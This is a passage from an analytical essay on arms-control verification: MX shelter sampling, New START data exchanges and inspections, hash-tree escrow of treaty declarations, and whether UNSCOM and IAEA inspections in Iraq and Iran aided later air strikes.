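- Workers would assemble the missiles and launchers in a separate area, largely in the open, and move them slowly to the clusters along special roads.
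- Barriers would close off the clusters. Removing one to bring in another missile would leave marks that a satellite could see.
- Each shelter would have two viewing ports in its roof. At least once a year, crews would dig away five feet of earth and take off the covers.

Morić and Korda use the term *cooperative technical means* for this kind of remote monitoring, which the watched state assists. The Air Force estimated that the barriers and ports would cost about $1 billion. William Perry, the Pentagon official in charge of the design, thought this a reasonable price for setting a precedent. The United States hoped that the Soviet Union would make its own future mobile missiles equally easy to check.

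A satellite watching the assembly area could count the missiles going into the clusters without showing where they went next. GAO thought this was enough to prevent undetected deployments and recommended that the Pentagon reconsider the other features, especially the ports. That is fair if every missile comes from the plant under observation. The ports would have helped detect missiles built elsewhere or brought in by a route the satellites had missed.

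It is hard to judge how well Soviet analysts could have seen through the ports. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), a public summary of the alternatives, left out verification details because they were classified.

### What random checks can catch

The plan called for opening every shelter each year, but a random sample could have done much of the same work with far less digging. Suppose the United States hides an extra missile in 20 of the 200 clusters. The Soviet Union picks ten clusters at random, and American crews open all 23 shelters in each. The chance that all ten clusters are honest is

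(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

so the chance of catching at least one extra missile is about 66 per cent. The table shows how this changes with the scale of the cheating and the size of the sample.

| Clusters with an extra missile | Chance of detection if crews open 10 clusters | Chance if they open 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 66% | 89% |
| 50 | 95% | over 99% |

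Small violations are likely to go undetected, but they matter less. One extra MX would add ten warheads to a force of 2,000. Repeating the check makes detection more likely. If the United States kept its 20 extra missiles for three years, and the Soviet Union drew a new sample of ten clusters each year, the chance would rise to about 96 per cent.

An attacker would gain much less from the same check. While the ten clusters were open, a satellite could see which shelter held the missile in each. Someone attacking at that moment would need one warhead for each of those ten missiles and 23 for each of the other 190. The total would be 4,380 warheads, about 5 per cent fewer than the 4,600 needed otherwise. Afterwards, the crews could close the ports and move the missiles again. Opening all 200 clusters at once would be far more dangerous, because an attacker would then need only 200 warheads.

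Sampling works this well only if the watching side chooses the clusters. Otherwise, the other side will show only clusters without extra missiles. The other side must also not have time to drive an extra missile out after the choice is made, which the barriers would have helped prevent.

The scheme also depended on a transporter carrying a missile looking just like one carrying a simulator. GAO reported that engineers had not yet settled how to mask the differences. Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada worried that an intelligence or technical breakthrough would make the system obsolete before it was ready.

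AI makes that worry more serious because software could compare years of images and other sensor records for slight differences in how the transporters moved or how long they stopped. Even if it could only reliably narrow the choice to five shelters in each cluster, an attacker would need 1,000 warheads instead of 4,600, and the United States might not know that anything had changed.

### Why Reagan dropped the shelters

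Congress approved the 4,600-shelter plan in its 1981 defence authorisation, but President Ronald Reagan cancelled it on 2 October 1981. He argued that however many shelters the United States built, the Soviet Union could build "more missiles, more quickly, and just as cheaply" (Reagan, 1981, *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session With Reporters*).

Perry had told the Senate nearly the opposite. He said the United States could add shelters for no more than it would cost the Soviet Union to add warheads. The layout left room for about 6,900 shelters without taking more land, and missile defences could protect the few occupied shelters. He considered an all-out race almost unthinkable, but he did discuss a Soviet force of 30,000 warheads, more than six for each of the 4,600 shelters.

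The dispute was partly about cost and partly about arms control. The Pentagon had designed the system to withstand a Soviet force within the SALT II limits, but SALT II had not been ratified. GAO pointed out that without a cap on warheads, nobody could predict how many shelters would be enough. Hiding the missiles' positions would protect them only if something limited the number of Soviet warheads.

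There were other reasons to drop the plan. GAO put the cost of building the system and running it until 2000 at about $34 billion in 1978 prices, or $70 billion with expected inflation. Laxalt told the hearing that the construction workers alone would make up the third-largest city in Nevada. People in Nevada and Utah worried about water, grazing land and whether the military would eventually fence off far more land than it had promised.

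Reporters asked Reagan whether he had dropped the plan because Carter had proposed it, or because the Mormon Church and his friend Laxalt opposed it. He denied both and cited an expert panel's findings. His objection to the shelters may have been sound, but his immediate replacement was to put some of the new missiles in existing silos, which were no better hidden. When a reporter pointed out that the Soviet Union presumably knew where those silos were, Reagan replied that strengthening them would help for a time.

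### What New START counted

Some later treaties added declarations and inspections to satellite monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the two sides reported the number, type and location of the weapons a treaty limited, then checked each other's reports. They accepted inspections gradually, first for medium-range missiles and later for long-range ones.

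New START, signed in 2010 and in force from February 2011, set three limits for each country.

| Limit | What it covered |
|---|---|
| 700 | Deployed long-range missiles and nuclear bombers |
| 800 | Launchers for those missiles and nuclear bombers, whether deployed or not |
| 1,550 | Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber |

The rule for bombers made counting easy but understated how many weapons they could carry. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia 1,718. Both figures are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, mainly because they include bombs and missiles stored at bomber bases, so they are not evidence that either country broke the treaty.

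Twice a year, each government gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, listed by base. Between exchanges, it notified the other when, for example, a missile moved between facilities. Every missile and bomber had a unique code of letters and numbers that inspectors could compare with the database.

Identifiers made cheating riskier because inspectors could detect an extra missile without counting all of them. Suppose Russia declared 100 missiles of one type and secretly built ten more. Inspectors who saw 20 missiles at one base could not tell from the count alone whether any of them was extra, but a single missile whose code was missing from the database would be evidence of a violation. Copying a code from a declared missile would be risky too, because inspectors might find the same code in two places.

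### Inspections and covered warheads

Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Ten could be at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight at places with only non-deployed systems or at sites that had gone out of use. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile deployed there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts exposed its front end so the inspectors could count its warheads.

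The hosts could hide the warheads' shape and other design details under covers, as long as the inspectors could still count the warheads. Researchers have since tried to do something similar with information barriers, devices that measure a secret object and release only an agreed answer.

Random selection again made the system effective. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared. If all ten of a year's inspections at active bases went to missile bases and each checked one random missile, the chance of finding at least one violation would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10).

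Russia's mobile missiles received more protection than its silos. The database listed each launcher's identifier and home base, but Russia did not have to report where launchers went on patrol, and inspectors had no right to follow them. The United States could therefore know how many launchers Russia had declared and which base each belonged to without learning their wartime hiding places.

Inspectors could visit only declared facilities, so if Russia had built an extra launcher and kept it somewhere else, the United States would have had to find it with satellites or spies. A few extra launchers would have been easier to hide than a large secret force, which would have needed crews, maintenance and exercises that increased the risk of detection.

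Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties, including New START's. This is encouraging, although some violations may have gone undetected. Under these systems, each side could check its inspectors' findings against the database and its own satellite images.

### The end of New START

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working on equal terms.

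On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He accused Western countries of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones and called it absurd that they were also asking to inspect such sites. He gave no evidence that treaty inspections had helped the attackers, and the bases were already easy to find on satellite images. But the accusation shows how hard it is to keep inspections going when one party is helping to arm a country that is striking the other's nuclear bases.

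Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits, but the exchange of treaty data broke down during 2023. The United States began withholding its own data and notifications in response. Morić and Korda wrote in November 2025 that the two countries still told each other about ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for another year, but no binding agreement had replaced the treaty when it expired in February 2026. Satellites can still count silos, submarines in port and bombers on the ground. They cannot normally show how many warheads are inside a missile, so the loss of inspections matters most for counting warheads. Morić and Korda had warned that the United States and Russia could add hundreds of warheads to their existing missiles, possibly doubling their deployed arsenals within a few years.

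### A sealed list of weapon sites

New START worked partly because the United States and Russia already knew a lot about each other's bases. A smaller country may have much more to lose from a full declaration. American plans for verifying North Korea's disarmament began with North Korea listing the location, type and status of all its nuclear weapons. It would have handed over a list of targets before knowing whether the talks would succeed.

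Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose a way around this. North Korea would write the complete list at the start but reveal only a short code computed from it. It could later reveal one entry at a time, and the United States could check that nobody had changed it since the start.

The code comes from a *hash function*, a procedure that turns any message into a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The same message always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the message gives a very different one. The hash is easy to compute, but it should be practically impossible to recover the message from its hash or to find two messages with the same hash.

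A single hash of the entire list would force North Korea to reveal everything or nothing. Philippe and colleagues therefore use a *hash tree*, which combines the hashes in pairs. For a list of four sites with hashes L1 to L4, and with H standing for the hash function, the public code would be

root = H( H(L1, L2), H(L3, L4) )

North Korea would open the fourth entry by handing over its text, the hash L3 and the combined hash H(L1, L2). The Americans would hash the text to get L4, combine it with L3, and combine the result with H(L1, L2). If the final hash matched the root they received at the start, the entry must have been on the original list. The contents of the other three entries would remain secret.

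The proposed tree for North Korea is much larger because it has an entry for every point on a map grid, even the empty ones. The points are one minute of latitude or longitude (1.4 to 1.9 kilometres) apart, which matches the precision that existing treaties require for coordinates. The grid has 420 × 360 = 151,200 points, while the country is thought to have perhaps 100 to 200 relevant sites. Opening any one entry requires 18 accompanying hashes, one for each level of the tree.

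### A commitment and a challenge

Suppose North Korea has a warhead store at one of these points. Its officials write an entry giving the facility's type, coordinates and status. They add the hash of a second message, which lists the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. They can then reveal the site first and its contents later, for example just before an inspection.

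The entry also includes two random numbers. One comes from an outside party and proves that North Korea wrote the entry after receiving that number. The other is North Korea's own secret, and it prevents the Americans from guessing what unopened entries contain. Opening one entry can expose the hash of the neighbouring one, and without the secret number the Americans could hash a phrase such as "no site here" and see whether it matched.

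North Korea then gives the United States the root and agrees not to move weapons between sites. Over the following months, it reveals entries at a pace that depends on how the talks go. Inspectors visit each revealed site, compare what they find with the entry, and can tag the weapons with unique identifiers. If the talks collapse after ten entries, the United States knows only those ten locations.

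Now suppose an American satellite spots suspicious activity at a place North Korea has not yet revealed. The United States sends the coordinates, and North Korea has to open the entry for that location. If the entry shows a weapons site, North Korea had declared it, and inspectors can visit later. If the entry shows nothing there, North Korea has to allow a special inspection to prove it. North Korea cannot add the site after receiving the challenge, because the changed entry would no longer match the root.

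The order of the inspections matters too. The United States would learn more if it could choose entries at random, as in the MX example. North Korea would probably prefer to start with sites the Americans already know about, which would protect its secrets but provide much weaker evidence about the rest of the list.

### What the sealed list cannot prove

The mathematics can show that North Korea has not changed its list, but not that the list was true to begin with. North Korea could enter "no site" at the location of a secret warhead store, and the root would look just as valid. Even opening every declared weapons site to inspectors would not reveal the omission.

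Inspecting random points on the map would hardly help. If North Korea had left five sites off the list, ten random visits would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of finding one. Sampling was far more powerful for the MX because the shelters were visible from space and the Soviet Union knew how many there were. In North Korea, the United States would need intelligence on where to look. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of a successful challenge would encourage North Korea to declare everything. That is likely for large sites, but less likely for a few warheads in an unmarked tunnel.

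The United States could also use challenges to search for weapons sites. It would learn from each answer whether a suspected place is one, which is useful to an attacker even if no inspector ever goes there. An agreement would probably have to limit the number of challenges. The United States would have its own reason to make few of them, since each challenge reveals something about what its satellites or spies have found.

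The hash function must stay secure for years, because a rival can store the root and every hash it receives. Philippe and colleagues estimate that finding two messages with the same 256-bit hash by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts, far beyond any practical computation. But older hash functions have failed. In 2017, researchers produced the first such pair for SHA-1, which had been widely used. Philippe and colleagues propose combining several functions, so that the scheme stays secure as long as one of them does. Each side could contribute a function it trusts.

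Mobile launchers are harder to fit into the scheme because a list of their positions soon goes out of date. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state could make a new commitment at regular intervals and link each one to the last. For launchers, this might mean sealing their positions every day and opening a few entries a month later. The other side could check those entries against its old satellite images without learning where the launchers were now. But month-old positions could still reveal regularly used roads and hiding places, so the state would have to limit how many it opened.

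### Later versions

The 2019 scheme developed from an earlier one for warhead inventories. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) describes that earlier scheme, which was designed to encourage reluctant states to make declarations early. It was meant for future treaties that would limit all nuclear warheads, including those in storage.

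UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, proposes combining a sealed declaration with something like the MX viewing ports. A state would not need a treaty partner. It would promise to limit its deployed silo-based missiles and periodically expose some silos to satellites to show they were empty. A public random number generator would help select the silos, so the state could not simply choose which ones to show.

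Suppose a country has 300 silos and declares 100 of them empty, but ten of those secretly contain missiles. Opening ten of the 100 at random would have about a 67 per cent chance of exposing the lie. An attacker would also learn which ten silos to ignore. At two warheads per silo, the attacker would need 20 fewer warheads out of 600, at least until the country moved its missiles.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a digital "Warhead Passport" for tracking individual warheads, including the shorter-range ones that past treaties left out. The system uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let one party prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, a government could prove that its declared warheads totaled no more than 1,550 without revealing any entry in the declaration.

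They present this as a way to avoid intrusive physical inspections, and it could reduce how much a state has to reveal in its declarations. But a proof about a database covers only the warheads listed in it, so a rival would still need inspectors, satellites or spies to look for any the state left out.

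## Inspections followed by air strikes: Iraq and Iran

Russia and the United States inspected each other under New START, and both had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not inspect anyone in return. They let international inspectors into sensitive sites, and the United States later bombed both countries. Each government said the inspectors had helped its attackers. The evidence for that claim is fairly strong for Iraq but weak for Iran.

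### UNSCOM in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to check the chemical, biological and missile disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked the nuclear disarmament.

UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments and relied on governments for leads. According to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992), the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. By mid-1992 they were running out of leads and had begun unannounced helicopter flights to suspected sites. Later they also monitored some Iraqi plants with cameras.

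Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. UNSCOM therefore began to investigate how Iraq was hiding things as well as what it was hiding. This brought the inspectors close to the security units that protected Saddam.

### What American intelligence gained

In January 1999, the newspaper article *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) cited US and UN officials who said the United States had listened, on and off for nearly three years, to the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried radio receivers into Iraq, and couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

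Some of the spying apparently went on without UNSCOM's knowledge. The media-criticism group FAIR quotes a Washington Post report of 2 March 1999 that US agencies had placed agents and espionage equipment in the UN teams for three years. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises the same report as saying that US intelligence had secretly rigged UNSCOM's equipment for handling pictures from the inspectors' cameras so that it could eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

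US officials at first admitted only part of this. They said they had received intelligence as a byproduct of the inspections but denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). By March, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would no longer repeat categorical denials. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that his staff had spied or helped spies, and he may have been sincere if the Americans had not told him everything. Confidants of UN secretary-general Kofi Annan said he found the evidence convincing, according to press reports collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

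### The strikes of December 1998

In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was obstructing inspections. He then withdrew his teams for their safety, and the United States and Britain began bombing on 16 December. FAIR points out that newspapers later wrote, wrongly, that Iraq had expelled the inspectors. The inspectors did not return until late 2002.

It is less certain that UNSCOM's information helped choose the targets. The Arms Control Association describes reports, based on sources in Annan's office, that information about Saddam's security services helped Washington target his regime. Arkin (1999) writes in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that one of the main targets was Saddam's sleeping quarters outside Baghdad. In a passage quoted in Green Left's *Spies in UNSCOM*, he writes that an "intelligence bonanza from UNSCOM" had convinced American officials that bombing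 Saddam's internal apparatus would unhinge him.

The target list included a bedroom, which suggests that the attack had a wider purpose than disarmament. The list does not show who supplied the coordinates. Satellites could have located the buildings, but intercepted radio traffic would have been a better guide to which building Saddam used and who guarded it. Recordings carried abroad by hand would have been too old to show where he was on a given night, but they could still have shown habits and chains of command, which change more slowly. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that tracking his movements was one of the operation's aims.

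An administration spokesman quoted by CBS News said that no intelligence gathered "to support UNSCOM" had gone to regime-change activities. This denial does not cover intelligence gathered through UNSCOM for other purposes, or air strikes that officials did not classify as regime change. Reports in several newspapers and a partial official admission provide strong evidence of the spying. It is plausible that the intelligence was used for targeting, but the evidence for this comes from unnamed officials and the choice of targets.

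In 1999 a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan. This would reduce divided loyalties but would not protect the inspectors from bugged equipment.

### Why Saddam obstructed the inspectors

After the 2003 invasion, US investigators found that Iraq had none of the banned weapons. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam kept obstructing the inspectors because he feared for his regime.

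He had reason to. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and inspection visits reportedly gave the CIA a chance to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq's Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate its concealment work without learning about his bodyguards. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

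The usual explanation, that Saddam was bluffing, does not account for why Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at palaces and security offices. On this view, he wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, to think he might still have chemical or biological weapons, but blocking inspectors at an ordinary factory would have raised the same doubts. According to Coe and Vaynman, Koblentz also found no evidence for this explanation and a good deal against it. The motive is still plausible, and American investigators after the war gave deterring Iran as a reason.

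Iraq may instead have obstructed inspectors simply because it had weapons to hide, as it did in the early 1990s. The same office hid weapons and guarded Saddam, so the list of blocked sites doesn't show whether Iraq was protecting the weapons or him. The tapes are better evidence of motive, as is the continued obstruction after the programmes had stopped.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some of their analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his safety. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if full inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them and the war would not have happened. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because it assumes that the weapons were largely why Washington wanted to remove Saddam. If Washington would have kept trying to remove him anyway, proving that he had disarmed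 would have gained him little.

### Monitoring under the 2015 Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The main concern was enrichment, which uses fast-spinning centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and weapons need about 90 per cent.

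Under the 2015 nuclear deal, IAEA inspectors monitored Iran's enrichment plants, uranium stocks and centrifuge workshops. Iran also gave them broader access to information and sites under an agreement called the Additional Protocol. But the deal did not give them easy access to military bases, including some where Iran had reportedly tested explosives useful for a nuclear bomb. Coe and Vaynman think this omission made the deal possible, because visits to the bases could have given the United States targeting information.

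Austin Long, a political scientist then at Columbia University, thought even the civilian inspections would be useful to an attacker. In Good Authority's *If you really want to bomb Iran, take the deal* (2015), he urged supporters of military action to accept the agreement. He argued that inspectors would map the workshops Iran would need to replace bombed centrifuges. Iran would also move most of its centrifuges to Natanz, which was easier to bomb than the deeply buried plant at Fordow. If Iran tried to evade inspections, American intelligence would learn from its behaviour where to look. Long also suggested that Congress demand more money for target development in return for approving the deal.

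The United States left the deal in May 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. They still visited declared plants under an older agreement Iran had signed as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-nation board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection duties. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing that morning.

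The United States joined on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. They hit a research reactor still under construction and seven facilities that had held nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). IAEA inspectors were in Iran when the attacks began, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw them all.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The agency reported that inspectors had last checked the stock a few days before the attack. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

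### What Iran accuses the agency of

Iran's official complaints during the war were about the IAEA's conduct. Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wrote to Grossi four times between 13 and 22 June, in letters published in the agency's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). He accused Grossi of ignoring warnings, failing to condemn the attacks and acting as an accomplice. He also objected to Grossi's public remark that "very, very destructive force" was needed, apparently to damage Iran's buried sites. The letters do not accuse the agency of giving inspection data to Israel.

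On 12 June the Iranian news agency Tasnim released documents that it said proved Grossi was following Israeli orders. Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025) describes a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador asked Grossi, who did not yet lead the IAEA, for a meeting, and emails about academic panels. An Iranian digital-rights specialist doubted that the documents were authentic, partly because Tasnim published them only as screenshots. Even if they are genuine, they do not show anyone handing over inspection data.

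The Fars news agency made a more serious claim, which TASS relayed. Citing an unnamed Iranian intelligence official, Fars said the IAEA had given Iran's confidential letters to Israel, along with the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom were later murdered.

According to Sputnik's *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025), Eslami said in November 2025 that only the IAEA had known about the first nuclear site Israel hit, a plant making fuel for the Tehran research reactor. If he meant the fuel-plate plant at Isfahan, the claim is wrong, because IAEA reports had named that plant for years.

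Iran's intelligence minister has separately accused Israel of spying on Grossi, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. Such spying would not require the agency's help. In May 2025 the IAEA reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). If Iran could obtain the agency's documents, Israel or the United States might be able to as well, but that is only an inference.

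The agency has admitted one lapse. After an inspection at Fordow on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took to Vienna some pages of design information that should have stayed in the agency's room at the plant. The pages included some description of the interior. The agency returned them on 26 May and expressed regret, but said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that confidentiality had not been breached. Iran barred both inspectors. The United States bombed Fordow less than four weeks after their return, so the suspicion is understandable, but there is no public evidence that anyone copied the pages.

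The IAEA also receives information from Iran's enemies. Iran's atomic energy organisation complained that some of the evidence against the country came from "an archenemy of Iran", according to Iran Daily's *Israel behind 'sabotage, contamination' in disputed sites*. The IAEA (2009) said that it checks such information before using it, and that its reports include what the providers have allowed it to share with Iran. Iran may therefore be unable to see all the evidence behind an accusation, whereas members of the nuclear test-ban organisation all receive the same recordings.

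### The IAEA's software

Several of the accusations concern Mosaic, a $50 million modernisation of the IAEA's inspection software. Much of it is ordinary office software. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) cites the agency's description of Mosaic as an application for planning, reporting and reviewing field inspections.

The analytical part is more sensitive. Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018) reported that this part used a tool from Palantir, which had adapted its predictive-policing software for the inspectors. Palantir now also supplies the Maven targeting system.

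The software takes in satellite photographs, social media posts and the agency's classified databases. By 2018 it could draw on about 400 million "digital objects" from around the world, 30 times as many as three years earlier. It maps the links between people, places and nuclear material. Inspectors used these maps to plan and justify unscheduled visits, of which there were 60 in Iran between 2016 and May 2018.

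Suppose a company in Isfahan orders unusual vacuum pumps, one of its engineers has written about centrifuges, and a satellite image shows new cooling equipment on its roof. None of these facts proves that the company is enriching uranium, but the software could link them, and an inspector might then ask to visit. The same information would give an attacker the building's location and the engineer's name. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants and also killed nuclear scientists.

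False information is also a risk. In 2018 Israel said its agents had stolen 55,000 files on Iran's past nuclear work, and several parties wanted the IAEA to examine them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group warned that even a small amount of false data could trigger unnecessary inspections and wreck the deal. Andreas Persbo, a verification specialist, said that analysts who feed a false assumption into such a system can end up convincing themselves "that shadows are real".

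The IAEA told Bloomberg that the program ran in "a secure environment" and within its legal framework. Palantir, which had early funding from the CIA, declined to comment. In October 2025 Grossi said that AI tools help to filter and order information but that inspectors draw the conclusions, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of his remarks. His statement answers the charge that software decides who is guilty, but leaves open whether an outsider could get at the data.

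The Brownstone Institute's *Did AI Almost Start World War III?* repeats a claim that Iran's leaked documents showed Grossi sharing Mosaic's output with Israel. The meeting request and panel emails that Tasnim published do not show this. Byline Times (2026) reports an allegation that Mosaic detected a surge in enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June 2025, and that Israel based its case for war on this. But the IAEA had finished its critical report on Iran by 31 May, and its uranium figures came from inspections and Iran's own records.

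Nothing made public shows that output from the IAEA's software reached the Israeli or American military. The suspicion that it did is easy to believe because Palantir supplies both the IAEA and the military, but a shared supplier is not evidence of shared data. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief has called the 2026 war the first large combat operation really driven by AI.

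### Iran's limits on inspections

On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met. In August Iran proposed to consider each inspection of an undamaged site separately, and to negotiate about the bombed sites only after sending a report on them. The IAEA replied that Iran could not legally suspend its duties, but offered to discuss methods that took account of Iran's security concerns.

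Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September. Iran had taken no steps to carry them out by mid-November, and it ended the agreement on 20 November after the agency's board passed another critical resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran did allow some inspections, and by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

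The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, a heavy-water plant, and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. Since the attack, inspectors have been allowed into only Bushehr. In June 2026 the US vice-president said Iran had agreed to inspections, but Iran denied it, according to a discussion at the Carnegie Endowment.

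In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the US president was threatening further attacks. It also cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect confidential data. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

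### Did the inspections make the strikes possible?

The table gives a rough assessment of how useful different kinds of inspection data on Iran would be to an attacker.

| Information | How long it stays accurate | Could an attacker get it without inspectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a large plant | Years | Usually |
| Layout of an underground plant | Years | With difficulty |
| Location of centrifuge workshops | Months to years | Partly |
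| Amount and enrichment of uranium | Weeks | Poorly |
| Location of the uranium containers | Until someone moves them | Sometimes |

Attackers probably did not need inspectors to find the main plants. The Jerusalem Post argues that Iran has usually admitted to secret sites only after Israeli, American or other Western intelligence services exposed them. The newspaper is not neutral on Iran, but Israel's theft of Iran's nuclear archive supports its point that these services had access to Iran's nuclear secrets.

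The new Isfahan plant is another piece of evidence, because the IAEA could not have given anyone its coordinates. Iran did not declare the plant's location, inspectors never reached it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is. Iran says the plant was attacked anyway. But diplomats think it is inside a tunnel complex that also held enriched uranium, so the attackers may have hit the plant without knowing it was there.

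Long's argument is stronger for layouts, workshops and stocks of uranium, which are hard to see from space. But by June 2025 Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops for more than four years, so what they had learned there was old. Their information on the uranium was current, but the agency reported much of it to its board every quarter. The United States has a seat on the board, so it didn't need a leak to get those reports.

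The inspectors' findings also helped the attackers politically. In 1998 President Clinton announced the strikes on Iraq on the basis of Butler's report. In 2025 Israel struck the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, and both Israel and the United States cited the agency's report to justify their attacks, according to PassBlue. This political use of the findings is much better documented than any transfer of target information. Inspectors therefore face a difficult choice, because an accurate report can help justify a war, but softening it to prevent one would make their work worthless as verification.

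The loss of inspections has reduced what is known about Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA is supposed to check Iran's highly enriched uranium every month but has not verified it since June 2025. Grossi's figure of ten bombs implies that each would need about 44 kilograms of the 60 per cent material, so losing track of a tenth of the stock means losing track of enough for one bomb. The agency also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has or whether it is still enriching uranium.

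Satellite images have not replaced inspections. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles were doing. Israel and the United States may know more from their spies, but they cannot prove what they know to other governments without exposing their sources. Iran cannot prove that the uranium is still there, or that it is not building a bomb.

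Readmitting inspectors would reduce that uncertainty but could also reveal where the surviving uranium is, the information an attacker would need most. In November 2025 the board asked Grossi to report the uranium's locations, quantities and enrichment levels. Grossi could leave out the locations, just as a missile count can leave out coordinates, but the inspectors would still know them, so Iran would have to trust that nobody else could read the inspectors' files.

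## Data given to both sides: Sinai, missile warning and eastern Ukraine

Iran had no way to check who else saw what the IAEA's inspectors had learned. If two rivals receive the same observations from the same source, each at least knows what the other has received from it. The nuclear test-ban network already shares data this way, and Open Skies did the same with copies of its images. Governments have also tried sharing data on front lines and missile launches, where fresh information is much more useful in a war.

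| Arrangement | Who controlled the sensors | When each side got the data | Possible use in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground sensors in the Sinai, 1976–1980 | United States | Both within about five minutes | Little, and mostly to the defender |
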